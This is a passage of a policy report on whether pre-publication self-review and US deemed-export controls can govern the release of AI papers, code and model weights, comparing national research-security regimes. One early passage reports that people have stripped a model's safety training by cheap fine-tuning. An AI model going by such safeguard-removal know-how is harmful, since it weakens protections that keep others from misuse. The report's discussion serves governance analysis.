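# Can Pre-Publication Self-Review and Deemed-Export Rules Govern the Release of AI Research and Model Weights?

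## What can be released, and the two kinds of rule

Research security covers measures to stop others, chiefly foreign states, from misappropriating or misusing research, data and know-how. *Research Security in Science and Technology* (Pernin, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into three pillars: protection of the results and products of research, transparency and disclosure, and governance. Two research security measures apply when knowledge is released to others. In pre-publication self-review, researchers or their institution check a paper, dataset or model for security risks before making it public. The deemed-export rule, part of United States export law, treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's country.

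Pre-publication self-review and deemed-export rules developed around laboratories, universities and manufacturers. AI developers now make similar decisions about what to disclose, often to larger audiences. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek put its reasoning model R1 online for anyone to download, and OpenAI did the same with two gpt-oss models that August. Whether the older mechanisms can govern such releases depends on what the developer shares and with whom.

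### What a developer can release

The least specific thing a developer can publish is a paper describing a general idea and roughly why it works, such as that a model reasons better after training that rewards correct final answers. Turning the idea into a model still takes engineers, data, computing power and many failed runs. A paper with a detailed training method also gives the settings, the mix of data and the order of the training stages, which spares the reader much of the trial and error but not the expense. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Companies seldom publish their full training methods. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) observes that the technical papers and "model cards" companies issue with a new model are typically insufficient to replicate it. A journal can retract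 either kind of paper and a company can delete it from its website, but the people who read it will still know what it said.

Inference code runs a finished model, while training code produces one. Developers often publish only the inference code, as Meta does with its Llama models. With the training data, a recipient can look for errors or bias, or train a different model. Training code and data together matter most to someone who wants to repeat the work. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that users cannot rebuild a model from scratch without them, even if they have the model itself. A developer can remove code and data files from its own site but cannot control copies.

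Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. Whoever holds them can run and alter the model. An open-weight release lets anyone download them. People often call such models "open source", but "open-weight" is more accurate because most developers withhold the training code and data. Weights are expensive to produce but cheap to copy. With open weights, a hospital can run the model on its own machines so that patient records never leave the building, and a small firm can adapt it to a language that the developer ignored.

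Recipients of the weights can also weaken a model's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a recipient can undo much of this by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen examples. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers stripped the safety training from a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters (individual weights) for under $200 of computing. Toh and Jain oppose publishing the weights of frontier models and chose their evidence accordingly, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove once the weights are public. Its contributors see more promise in filtering harmful material out of the training data, though this may weaken some useful abilities.

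An open-weight release is also irreversible. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delist a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a motivated person can still find a copy that someone stored or posted elsewhere. The developer also can't repair a fault in copies already downloaded, because each holder decides whether to install an update. Licence terms still apply after the download, but they are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention the allegation that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

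Someone who holds a model's weights may still be unable to use them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which makes a component available, from access, which includes the computing infrastructure and skill needed to use it. The gap can be wide for a model such as Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026 and which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that what a small hospital or a national laboratory can run depends on memory, the number of specialised chips, integration work and whether smaller derivatives exist. These requirements limit misuse only partly, because a well-equipped team can remove a model's safeguards once and post the result for others.

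Hosted access means using a model that runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers, without receiving the weights. Some users type into an application, and others send requests from their own software through an interface known as an API. A few developers also let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the host's machines. Toh and Jain list controls that the host keeps: it can monitor use, limit its rate, spot anomalies, cut off a customer, improve the safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. But users keep the answers they have already received. Researchers have also removed a hosted model's protections through its fine-tuning interface, although in that case the provider can detect the attempt and revoke access.

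A developer can move from hosted access to open weights but not back. An outsider could still object to the release in the interval between the two, which varies widely. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* gives 264 days between OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 in 2019 and the publication of its largest weights, eleven days for Kimi K3, and none for Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss, whose weights appeared on the day of the announcement.

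### Judging the content, or checking the recipient

Self-review lets the people who know the work consider what it might enable and then decide whether to publish it, hold back a part, or seek advice. The questions they consider are broad. The University of Malta asks its researchers whether a project involves dual-use technology (with legitimate civil uses alongside military or criminal ones) and whether it generates detailed technical knowledge, including algorithms and source code. The University of Cambridge's *Trusted research checklist* encourages researchers to consider what would happen if their research fell into the wrong hands. The Council of Canadian Academies recommends review throughout a project, since results can turn out more sensitive than expected. Its *Identifying and Safeguarding Sensitive Research of Concern* (2025) has researchers consult official lists and assess risks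 at the design stage, reassess as the work proceeds, and bring in outside specialists before wide publication to decide whether the results need limits on sharing.

Self-review can cover any risk the reviewer thinks of, whether or not it appears on a government list. Its weakness also comes from relying on the reviewer, who usually wants to publish and may know a great deal about the science but very little about who would misuse it.

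The deemed-export rule depends on who receives the technology or source code. It is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern items with both civil and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an arm of the US Commerce Department, administers them. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, anyone who releases technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States has exported it to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is, broadly, someone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident, or a protected person such as a refugee. "Technology" here means information rather than equipment, and it can be released through a conversation, an exchange of letters, or an inspection that lets a visitor see how something works. The New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export*,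 a guide for its own staff, gives the example of infrared camera technology released to a Chinese national in the United States, which the law may treat as a transfer in China.

Whether a deemed export needs a licence depends on what the technology is, where the recipient comes from and works, and what the recipient will do with it. An organisation with controlled technology therefore has to know in advance how the regulations classify its information and who will see it. It need not judge for itself whether the disclosure is dangerous, because the government has already made that judgement by listing the technology and the destination.

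### One recipient or everyone

A selective transfer goes to recipients the holder has chosen, such as a doctoral student who joins a project, a new employee or a partner company. The holder can ask who they are, attach conditions, and refuse. The transfer often involves nothing tangible. Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities*, an article for university lawyers, notes that technology may be transferred through access, training or collaboration. In a public release, the holder cannot choose the recipients. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, write that an open-weight release exposes a model to every kind of actor at once, "with no mechanism to admit some actors and exclude others". This admission has some credibility because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese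 company Z.AI, publishes open weights itself.

Whether a release is selective or public depends on whether the holder can turn someone away, not on how many people receive it. A developer that lets two thousand approved laboratories download a model has made a selective transfer, while a file on an open web page is public even before anyone downloads it. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers consider several forms of selective release. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened hosted access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Each step before publication was selective. A company that gives its own foreign engineers access to unreleased weights also makes a selective transfer, even if it has no plans to publish them.

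The distinction nearly decides whether the deemed-export rule applies. The rule depends on checking a specific recipient, and a public release has none. US law also leaves most information outside the EAR once its holder has published it without restriction. An organisation may therefore need a licence to show a document to one foreign colleague, but not to post it publicly where that colleague and everyone else can read it. Self-review can cover both kinds of disclosure, since a researcher can weigh the risk of either. But a reviewer who finds a risk in a public release has fewer remedies short of refusal, because there is no particular recipient to vet.

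### Five tests for a rule

Whether a rule can govern a given release comes down to five tests.

1. **Does the rule reach the thing released?** A law that covers "technology" and "source code" was not written with a file of learned numbers in mind, and may treat a paper, a program and a set of weights differently. A checklist reaches whatever its questions mention.

2. **Does it reach the body that releases it?** A condition on a research grant binds the university that took the money and leaves a private company free. National law has trouble with a developer abroad, which matters when DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI are all Chinese.

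3. **Does it act before the release?** A host can correct a mistake about hosted access the next day. For weights or a paper, a rule that comes into play afterwards can punish the publisher and perhaps deter the next one, but it cannot undo the disclosure.

4. **Can anyone detect a breach?** Public releases are easy to see, since their purpose is to attract users. A selective transfer can happen in a corridor. The disclosures that are easiest to prevent by vetting the recipient are thus among the hardest to police.

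5. **Does stopping this release keep the capability from others?** If an equivalent is already on offer elsewhere, a refusal costs the publisher something and protects nobody.

The fifth test corresponds to what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls marginal risk, the extent to which a release increases risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Marginal risk is hard to estimate, and Tse and colleagues complain that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a new model with what people can already get. The test can also miss cumulative risk, because each release in a series may pass by adding only a little to the one before while the total grows large. In February 2026, the same report estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. On that estimate, withholding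 one model may give defenders months to prepare, which could be worthwhile if they use the time.

An example from engineering shows how the tests work. Suppose a manufacturer in Ohio shows a visiting foreign engineer a drawing of a high-precision grinding machine. Even if the engineer takes no copy or photograph, the deemed-export rule covers the drawing, because visual inspection counts as a release, provided that the drawing reveals controlled technology and not merely what a sales brochure would show. The rule also covers the manufacturer, since the EAR apply in principle to items in the United States whoever holds them. If the visit requires a licence, the firm must have one before the engineer sees the drawing. Violations are hard to detect, because no customs officer watches the meeting, and BIS may never hear of it unless the firm keeps good visitor records or somebody talks. The result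 of the last test depends on the market. If a competitor in a third country would sell the same design to the engineer's employer, a refusal in Ohio delays the employer only by the time it takes to place another order.

Under self-review, the firm's own engineers would consider what the drawing might help the visitor build. They could withhold it even if it appeared on no control list, but they could also show it unless another rule prohibited that.

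If the firm instead prints the drawing in a trade journal, anyone can see that it has done so, and the visitor can read it at home. Yet the deemed-export rule no longer applies, because published information is outside the EAR. The firm cannot recall the issue, just as a developer cannot recall weights that strangers have downloaded. But a reader of the journal, unlike someone who has the weights, still has to build the machine.

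## How universities screen publications, data and partners

Universities do most of their security screening long before there is a manuscript, and they screen people and partners far more than content. A hypothetical project shows the order of the checks. A robotics laboratory at a Japanese university wants to train a model that steers drones without satellite navigation. It will work with a foreign company, host a visiting researcher from halfway through the project, share data abroad and finally publish. The example is set in Japan because an expert panel of the country's Cabinet Office issued unusually detailed instructions, including the forms, in December 2025. Their title, *研究セキュリティの確保に関する取組のための手順書* (2025), means roughly "procedures for ensuring research security". Other countries handle some of the steps quite differently.

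### From the grant application to the manuscript

The Japanese procedures apply only to funding programmes that a ministry has designated because a leak of their technology would harm economic security. The ministry picks them from competitive public funding for research that will be open to publication. Until the government has a dedicated list of technologies, ministries work from 20 fields named in 2022, which include robotics, AI and machine learning. The drone project would probably qualify.

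The project head and all other team members, including students, each give the university 13 kinds of information. These cover education, jobs, research money, other support (such as honorary posts), co-authors, patents, past penalties and any part in a foreign talent programme, through which a state recruits researchers who work abroad. Each person signs a statement that the answers are current, true and complete. University staff then check the answers against publication and patent databases and two government watch lists, one Japanese and one American. They report to the funding agency on a questionnaire and, if they find a risk, name the safeguards they will adopt. The agency and the responsible ministry decide together whether those safeguards are enough, and can ask for more. A government help desk advises universities but will not make the judgement for them.

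Funders elsewhere collect similar information but divide responsibility for the decision differently, according to a comparison that the Japanese panel appended to its procedures. Canadian applicants declare whether their work touches a list of sensitive technologies and whether anyone on the team belongs to a research organisation that the government has named. If a private partner takes part, they also fill in a separate risk form. The Canadian funder judges the proposed safeguards itself and asks the security agencies to assess the risk when it sees the need. British applicants tell the funder how sensitive the work is and who will do it, but the university is responsible for the final decision.

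In the United States, how universities screen their research depends partly on which agency funds it. The National Science Foundation has required certificates of security training from applicants since December 2025, according to CITI Program, which sells such training, and the agency expects universities to keep documents on foreign appointments ready for inspection. The Pentagon has reviewed proposals for foreign conflicts of interest under a June 2023 policy. Lawyers writing on JD Supra warned universities that the factors in that policy could lead the Pentagon to deny funding.

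The university must check that its contract with the drone laboratory's foreign company properly covers the scope of the work, access to data, intellectual property and confidentiality. The funding agency must check the company's finances and ownership and whether it appears on a watch list. The panel calls this second check "desirable" for the university, meaning that it recommends the check but does not require it. If there is a risk, the project can usually go ahead under conditions. The university might restrict access to rooms and data, move the work off campus, choose more carefully who attends meetings, or put a student on an employment contract to gain more authority over them. The panel asks for measures in proportion to the risk.

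An American laboratory can lose its grant for collaborating with certain foreign institutions. The US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, keeps a list of them under Section 1286 of a 2019 defence law. The list names 130 academic and research institutions in China, Russia and Iran, including Fudan University, Moscow State University and Sharif University of Technology. Since fiscal year 2026, the department may not spend money on fundamental research (research normally intended for publication) that involves collaboration with any of them. The ban also covers research that uses a listed institution's equipment, according to the department's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*.

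When the visiting researcher arrives halfway through the project, the Japanese university goes through the 13 items again for them. One item covers people who may be under the strong influence of a foreign state or employer, such as a student living on a foreign government's scholarship or a professor with a second post at a university abroad. The category comes from Japan's version of the deemed-export rule. The panel rules out discrimination by nationality, race, religion or culture. South Korea is more direct about nationality. At POSTECH, a science and technology university that publishes its internal rules, foreign researchers may in principle not join major government-funded projects in the security-sensitive class. A project that cannot do without them needs prior approval. Everyone on such a project signs a security pledge, including people who join late.

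Japanese procedures for transferring data abroad are fairly lenient. The contract check is compulsory, but the panel only recommends that the university review the project's data-management plan and computer systems. POSTECH requires two locks wherever researchers keep sensitive data. In China, the institution must approve data transfers abroad in advance, and the Ministry of State Security has publicised the case of a university employee who skipped this step. While on a research visit abroad, the employee kept unpublished raw data on a foreign cloud drive and in a personal email account. According to the ministry, a foreign partner extracted the data and published the findings first. The authorities held both the employee and the "relevant responsible personnel" to account. The state-run newspaper Global Times relayed the case in June 2026 without naming anyone.

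By the time the drone team has a manuscript, several offices have examined the team's members and partners, but none of them has to read the paper for security. The Japanese panel considers it desirable for universities to collect information on what their staff publish and patent, which gives the university a record but no power to block publication. American policy is similar. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) explains that research security in the United States deals mainly with researchers' relationships and behaviour, while classification and export controls deal with information. NSDD-189, a presidential directive of 1985, favours the open publication of fundamental research. Federal agencies must also require free public access, without embargo, to the papers and supporting data from their grants.

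At POSTECH, a team with a security-sensitive project cannot present or disclose its results until it has written a security plan and the university's Research Security Review Committee has approved it. Afterwards, the team collects any confidential material it handed out and keeps a record of the disclosure. Chinese institutions must review their researchers' papers for confidentiality before submission. China's Ministry of State Security described a researcher who sent work to international journals and conferences without this review. The damaging details were the core structure of a piece of equipment, key technical parameters and sample data. They were in the appendix and supplementary files, so a reviewer who read only the main text would have missed them.

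In machine learning, too, the paper presents the ideas, while much of the practical value is in the accompanying code and weights. POSTECH's rule covers research outcomes in general, so it would presumably apply to the drone model's weights as well as the article, if the project had been classed as sensitive from the start. In Japan or the United States, the laboratory could post the weights online without a security review, unless export law or the terms of its grant prevented it.

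### Law, funding conditions and advice

These national systems differ in what they examine and in their legal force. Some bind every institution, some only those that take certain public money, and some are voluntary guidance.

| System | Main instrument | Force | Who decides | Security check of the manuscript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NSPM-33 and the 2024 guidelines | Funding condition | Institution certifies its programme; agency decides on the grant | None |
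| United Kingdom | Trusted Research guidance and advice team | Advice, alongside funders' conditions and binding export and investment law | University | Left to the university |
| Canada | Declarations on technology, affiliations and private partners | Funding condition | Funder | Not part of the declarations |
| European Union | Council Recommendation of 2024 | Advice | Research institution, within national law | No common rule |
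| Japan | Procedures of December 2025 | Guideline that becomes a condition of designated programmes | University assesses; funder and ministry judge the safeguards | None; a record of papers is desirable |
| South Korea | National Research and Development Innovation Act | Law | University committee | Required for security-sensitive projects |
| China | Confidentiality review by the institution | Mandatory, with penalties | Institution | Required |

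The American system rests on National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which President Trump signed in January 2021. It directs federal agencies to require a research security programme at institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding. Prabhakar (2024), then director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, set out the requirements in *Guidelines for Research Security Programs at Covered Institutions*. An institution must certify four elements, none of which requires anyone to read a manuscript: cybersecurity, foreign travel security, research security training, and export-control training for those who work with controlled technology. The travel element requires a course at least every six years and, where an agency sees a particular risk, a record of trips.

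Certification is a written statement by the institution that it meets the requirements. Lawyers writing on Mondaq in 2026 noted that each agency sets its own start date and then allows up to 18 months, so some deadlines extend into 2027. They also warned that an inaccurate certificate could expose a university to liability under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for federal money. In August 2026 Ohio State University agreed to pay $2.1 million to settle civil allegations that it had not disclosed employees' ties to Chinese institutions on projects for NASA and the National Science Foundation.

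Prabhakar's definition of a covered institution includes universities, federally funded research centres and nonprofit research institutes. It excludes commercial AI developers, however much federal money they receive, although she encouraged agencies to set similar requirements for other recipients above the threshold. In Japan, a company that applies to a designated programme goes through the same screening as a university. Neither country applies these conditions to a company that trains a model with its investors' money.

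The Japanese panel would not hold a university or its researchers responsible for a technology leak if they had followed all the required procedures. If a researcher deliberately makes false statements or conceals information, the panel proposes that the government treat the grant as fraudulently obtained and bar the researcher from applying for more. This gives researchers a reason to declare awkward ties, since declaring one usually leads to a safeguard, while hiding it could end their public funding.

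Britain's Trusted Research guidance campaign began in 2019. Since March 2022 universities have also been able to take difficult cases to the Research Collaboration Advice Team, a government unit with 19 staff, 13 of them advisers. Export control is among the matters the team handles most, which suggests that much of its advice concerns laws that universities must follow anyway. The government can also give orders. In September 2026 it told universities to stop working with the China General Technology Research Institute, which the British security services believe is a front for espionage. The Chinese government denied this.

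The European Union's Council Recommendation of May 2024 has no legal force. Research institutions bear the primary responsibility, and national authorities are supposed to help them with guidance and information about threats. Under this approach, an institution weighs its own exposure, the research field, the partner and the partner's country together. The European Commission's *Research Security Monitor 2025* (2026) advises against rules aimed at named countries, on the grounds that such rules can stigmatise researchers and cause institutions to overlook threats from elsewhere. National practice varies widely. France designates certain laboratories as restricted zones and controls who works in them and what they work on, whereas Germany's main research funder asks applicants with international partners to assess the risks themselves.

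South Korea classifies research for security project by project. A project is security-sensitive if it concerns defence, a technology the state regards as core, technology under export control, technology the country is developing because others will not transfer it, or anything else the university committee thinks needs protection. According to Digital Today, the science ministry planned to add a middle tier of "sensitive projects" in August 2026 to stop results from leaking overseas, and to fund security staff at universities from July. The new tier could bring more publications under review, depending on whether the ministry applies the stricter class's disclosure rules to it.

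China's review covers the broadest range of disclosures. Besides papers and data transfers, the Ministry of State Security warned researchers about posting photographs of laboratory equipment on social media and giving unguarded answers to questions at conferences. No committee can approve answers in advance, so for these the ministry relies on researchers to censor themselves. The ministry publishes cases as warnings and has an interest in deterrence. The cases are good evidence that the state punishes people who skip the review, but they don't show how often the review prevents a leak.

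### Evidence on how well the screening works

The British advice team has the longest record of any body discussed here that reports on its own work. By March 2026 it had worked with more than 155 institutions and handled over 500 cases, most of them raised by the universities themselves. AI was among the six topics on which it gave the most advice. The team surveyed institutions in 2023 and again in the summer of 2025. The UK government's *Research Collaboration Advice Team* (2026) reports that the second survey showed more confidence and more formal policies. But the institutions assessed themselves, the 2025 survey covered only those already in contact with the team, and the government gave no figures for the change. More confidence may mean that universities have become better at spotting a bad partner, or only that they now have a written policy and a contact for advice. The caseload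 averages about three cases per institution over four years, so either serious doubts are rare or most never reach the team.

Digital Science, a company that sells research-security tools, used its own publication database for a much larger study. Its October 2026 report covered more than 3 million papers from 2016 to 2025 that acknowledged US federal support. Xueying Han, who wrote the study, compared the affiliations of about 1.9 million researchers with lists of restricted entities kept by the United States and its allies. Among researchers who had been affiliated with both a restricted entity and an American institution, 48.2 per cent had held the American post for 24 months or less. Han argues that disclosure rules can miss these people because their affiliation on record during a short stay is normally the American host.

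This finding matters for the visiting researcher in the drone project, because a Japanese-style check of the past three years would probably turn up the earlier post, while a check of the visitor's current affiliation would not. An affiliation on a paper shows where someone worked, but not whether they told their host about an earlier job or passed anything on. The company also has a commercial interest in finding gaps that better screening could fill, although some of its results suggest a smaller problem. Only 2 per cent of researchers held an American and a restricted affiliation in the same year, and the share of papers with a restricted affiliation fell by 30 per cent between 2018 and 2025. Tighter rules may have caused part of the fall, but so may the pandemic, political tension, or researchers leaving out an affiliation that might get them into trouble.

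In 2026 the US government's view was that universities had not done enough. On 17 August the Department of War announced that it had directed 30 of them to audit their academic, financial and research ties with institutions on the Section 1286 list and with organisations associated with rebranded Confucius Institutes, which teach Chinese language and culture. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were among the 30, according to Chemistry World's *30 US universities ordered to audit foreign research partnerships*. To stay eligible for future federal research funding, each university had to assess how exposed its sensitive or export-controlled research was, adopt safeguards, end problematic partnerships and report by 31 August.

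The department declared success on 19 October, announcing that all 30 universities had dealt with the ties in question through more than 80 "termination-related actions". Some had also cut links with organisations that were not on the list, according to Military Times' *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026). The audits show that universities respond quickly to a threat to their funding, but they are much weaker evidence that any technology is safer. EdexLive's *30 US universities address research-security concerns involving foreign entities* pointed out that the announcement did not establish that every relationship was unlawful or that universities had knowingly transferred restricted technology. One of the ties cut was a study-abroad programme between the University of North Carolina and Fudan University. A university that has two weeks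 to examine a partnership, with its federal money at stake, has a strong reason to end it without finding out whether it was dangerous.

Supporters of the audits think the universities' record justifies them. In the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, argued that universities which repeatedly fail to follow basic security guidelines should face real consequences. The advocacy group AMAC cites a 2025 congressional investigation that found about 1,400 papers from a two-year period with both Pentagon funding and Chinese participants. More than half involved organisations from China's defence research and industrial base. That number is serious if collaboration passes on skills and unpublished results. Chinese readers had access to the papers whether or not a Chinese institution had helped to write them, so a partner check can protect only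 what the papers leave out. Critics told Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships 'damaging for both'* (2026) that the steady erosion of research ties harms both countries. Nobody has yet measured the research that the 80 terminations ended, or what the foreign partners would otherwise have learned.

### When the author is also the reviewer

Where no committee reads the manuscript, the people who wrote it judge its content, and they usually want to publish. Journals generally reward the kind of completeness that would worry a security reviewer. In the Chinese case of the supplementary files, for example, the researcher added the technical detail to improve the chances of acceptance, according to the Ministry of State Security.

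Authors may also lack the information they need. The G7 SIGRE Working Group (2024), which drew up best practices on research security for the seven governments, wrote that researchers have the most insight into their own research, while governments have more insight into trends in risk. The drone team knows that its model works in dense forest and fails over water, but not which foreign military has been looking for that capability. Officials who do know may be unable to tell the team because the intelligence is secret. Advice teams and help desks narrow this gap for universities that ask, but a researcher who suspects nothing has no reason to ask. The Japanese panel also concedes that no amount of information guarantees a correct judgement of a partner. It does not demand zero risk because it fears that researchers would then avoid international work altogether.

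Defenders of self-review argue that only specialists can judge a paper's content. An official who reads the drone paper will probably either approve it without understanding the equations and flight logs or stop it for the wrong reason, such as the word "drone" in the title. This is a good argument against sending manuscripts to a ministry, but it does not show that the specialist has to be the author. POSTECH gives the decision to a committee, and an institution can also ask outside specialists, as the Council of Canadian Academies advises. Finding the right specialist is difficult, because in a narrow field the only people who can follow the work are the author's friends and competitors, and a university committee may include neither.

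This helps to explain why most countries screen partners instead of papers. An administrator who knows nothing about robotics can compare a name with a list, record the result and defend it to an auditor. Reviewing a paper's content requires specialists, who are scarce. Digital Science's 3 million papers average about 300,000 a year, and spending one working day on each would occupy about 1,400 specialists full time, most of whom would otherwise be doing research.

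South Korea limits the burden by reviewing only projects classed as sensitive, but this depends on recognising those projects early. A team learns much of what a model can do only after training it. By then, the Japanese laboratory's remaining checks concern new members and the safeguards it has already promised, and nobody has to consider what others could do with the finished model.

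## How the deemed-export rule works, and why publication ends it

An American university or company that wants to show unpublished work to a foreign colleague must first check whether the EAR require a licence. That depends on the information, how it reaches the colleague, and the colleague's nationality and employer. Several exceptions remove the need for a licence, and the simplest is to publish the work.

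### From the information to the licence

The holder first checks whether the work is "subject to the EAR". BIS applies the EAR to every item in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world, with some exclusions. Weapons technology is excluded because the State Department regulates it. The EAR also excludes published information, the results of fundamental research, open patent applications, and anything a lecturer releases in a catalogue course or its teaching laboratory. Information is also outside the EAR if it does not meet the definition of "technology", which covers what is necessary to develop, produce, use, operate, install, maintain, repair, overhaul or refurbish an item. Software counts as an item, so a method for writing and training an AI system would probably be "technology", but a general theory of why neural networks learn probably would not.

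Next, the holder looks for the technology on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of items that may need a licence. Technology that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is labelled EAR99 and seldom needs a licence. For many entries on the list, BIS controls only technology that is "required" for the listed product, meaning the part "peculiarly responsible" for its controlled performance, so a listing may cover only part of a document. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) gives the example of a product that is controlled only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Three techniques together get the product to 399 MHz and two more take it past the limit, so only those two are required technology. If BIS listed AI models above some level of performance, it might likewise control only a few pages of a training manual, because most of the manual would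 be ordinary engineering.

The holder must then decide whether showing the work to the colleague would release it. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016) counts an inspection as a release only if it actually reveals the technology, which a brief look at a machine may not do. Theoretical access is not a release either, so a foreign engineer with an account on the server that holds a controlled file receives nothing until they open it. The person who uses a password to obtain controlled technology is the one who releases it. BIS made this explicit so that the unwitting victim of a hack would not be liable for the theft. Anyone who hands over the password knowing that an unlicensed release will follow needs the same authorisation as for the technology itself.

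AI systems complicate this step because they can produce information that nobody had stored. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) argues that a model's outputs can sometimes be controlled technology even if the model is not. A foreign employee who tests whether an unreleased model will help with chemical weapons might receive such an output. A log of opened files would not include it, so the article recommends that AI companies record employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses.

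If there is a release, the holder has to know whether the recipient is a foreign person. The category includes tourists, students, diplomats and employees, as well as companies organised abroad. A release to an engineer may require a licence in March but not in April if the engineer receives a green card in between.

Only the most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts, even if the person keeps an older one. BIS once said it would treat a Chinese citizen who later became Canadian as a Canadian. According to BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, last updated before 2013, an Indian citizen with permanent residency in Britain counts as British, even when visiting a German factory. If someone's status is uncertain, BIS looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties. Going by the most recent status is easy with a passport, but it is a crude measure of where knowledge will go, since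 a new citizen may keep ties to the old country. It can also be hard to tell whether someone has permanent residency abroad. Four commenters raised problems of this kind before the 2016 revision, and BIS agreed that the concerns had merit but left them for a later rule.

A recipient's employer can matter more than their nationality. In its FAQs, BIS compares two Indian citizens connected with an organisation on the Entity List, which names foreign bodies that face special licence requirements. The first used to work there and wants a job at an American firm. The firm may hire them and needs a licence only for technology that would require one for India. The second is still employed by the listed organisation but is on sabbatical. The firm needs a licence to share even technology with this person that it could otherwise share with India freely, because BIS regards the disclosure as a transfer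 to the employer.

If exporting the technology to the recipient's country would require a licence, the holder checks whether a licence exception applies. Some exceptions allow releases to nationals of partner countries, but Just Security notes that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, the largest group of foreign-trained elite AI researchers. If no exception applies, the holder applies to BIS for a licence and withholds the technology from the recipient while it waits. Each application covers one person. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) require a passport, a visa, work authorisation and a résumé that lists publications and military service and explains any gaps. The applicant must also say precisely what the person will do with the technology ("for research purposes" is not enough) and submit a technology control plan,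 a written procedure for controlling who can access the technology.

BIS's policy is to approve an application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the applicant accepts the license conditions, which usually include a yearly report on the foreign national's immigration and employment status. The guidelines also call for a statement on whether comparable technology is available abroad, but it can be brief, so it gives BIS little basis for judging whether a refusal would keep the capability from anyone.

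Employers who skip these steps risk civil fines under the EAR that can exceed $374,000 per violation, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Upadhyay (2026) notes in *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* that a company sponsoring a worker on an H-1B visa must certify on the petition whether it needs a licence to release technology to that worker.

### Source code, object code and weights

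The definition of a deemed export in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) covers technology and "source code (but not object code)". Source code is the program text that people write and read, and object code is the form that a computer runs. BIS does not explain the distinction there, but it fits the purpose of a rule about know-how. An engineer who reads the source code can learn how a program works and write another like it, whereas running the program mostly shows what it does. Object code is still software, and sending it out of the country is still an export.

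Model weights fit none of these categories well. The EAR define software as programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions, but weights are numbers that a separate program reads. They resemble object code in that nobody can read from them how the model works. Yet whoever holds them can retrain and adapt the model, as a programmer can adapt source code. Weights are also information that someone needs to operate the model, so they are arguably technology.

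Whether model weights are classed as technology, object code or neither would determine when a developer needs a licence. Suppose BIS listed a model's weights and required a licence for China. If the weights were technology, the developer would need a licence before giving a copy to a Chinese engineer in its San Francisco office. If they were object code, the developer would need a licence to send them to Shanghai but not to give them to the engineer. If they were neither technology nor software, the EAR would not cover them. In January 2025 BIS added a short-lived entry to the control list that classed weights as technology. In June 2026 it covered foreign employees more directly, with a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before releasing two named models to any foreign person.

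### What counts as publication

The classification matters much less once the weights are public, because the publication exclusion covers both technology and software. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* treats unclassified material as published when its holder has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Material qualifies if it is available in an open library, presented at a conference that any interested person can attend, or posted on a public website. A manuscript also qualifies when its author sends it to co-authors, editors or reviewers, intending to make it public if it is accepted.

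Publishing itself does not need a licence either. One of the official questions and answers that used to accompany the EAR, reproduced in Chan Robles' *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, concerns a scientist who wants to send a paper on a controlled subject to a foreign journal. The answer is that the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". BIS moved this guidance out of the regulations in 2016 but kept the principle.

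A developer can publish model weights and still own them, because BIS does not count copyright as a restriction on dissemination. Weights would probably not count as published if a website had to approve each applicant before a download, or if the licence forbade recipients to pass them on. Many open-weight licences allow redistribution but limit what people may do with the model. The definition concerns dissemination rather than use, which suggests that these releases also count as published, though the text does not mention them.

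Two kinds of published material stay under the EAR. One is certain encryption software, a holdover from earlier disputes over cryptography. The other is a computer file for making a firearm or its frame or receiver, if someone posts it online ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer. The firearm exception is the closer precedent for weights, because a machine can use the file directly, just as a computer can run weights even if their holder doesn't understand how they work. BIS could write a similar exception for listed weights. American developers could then no longer free those weights from the EAR by publishing them, although Chinese companies could go on publishing theirs.

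### Fundamental research before it is public

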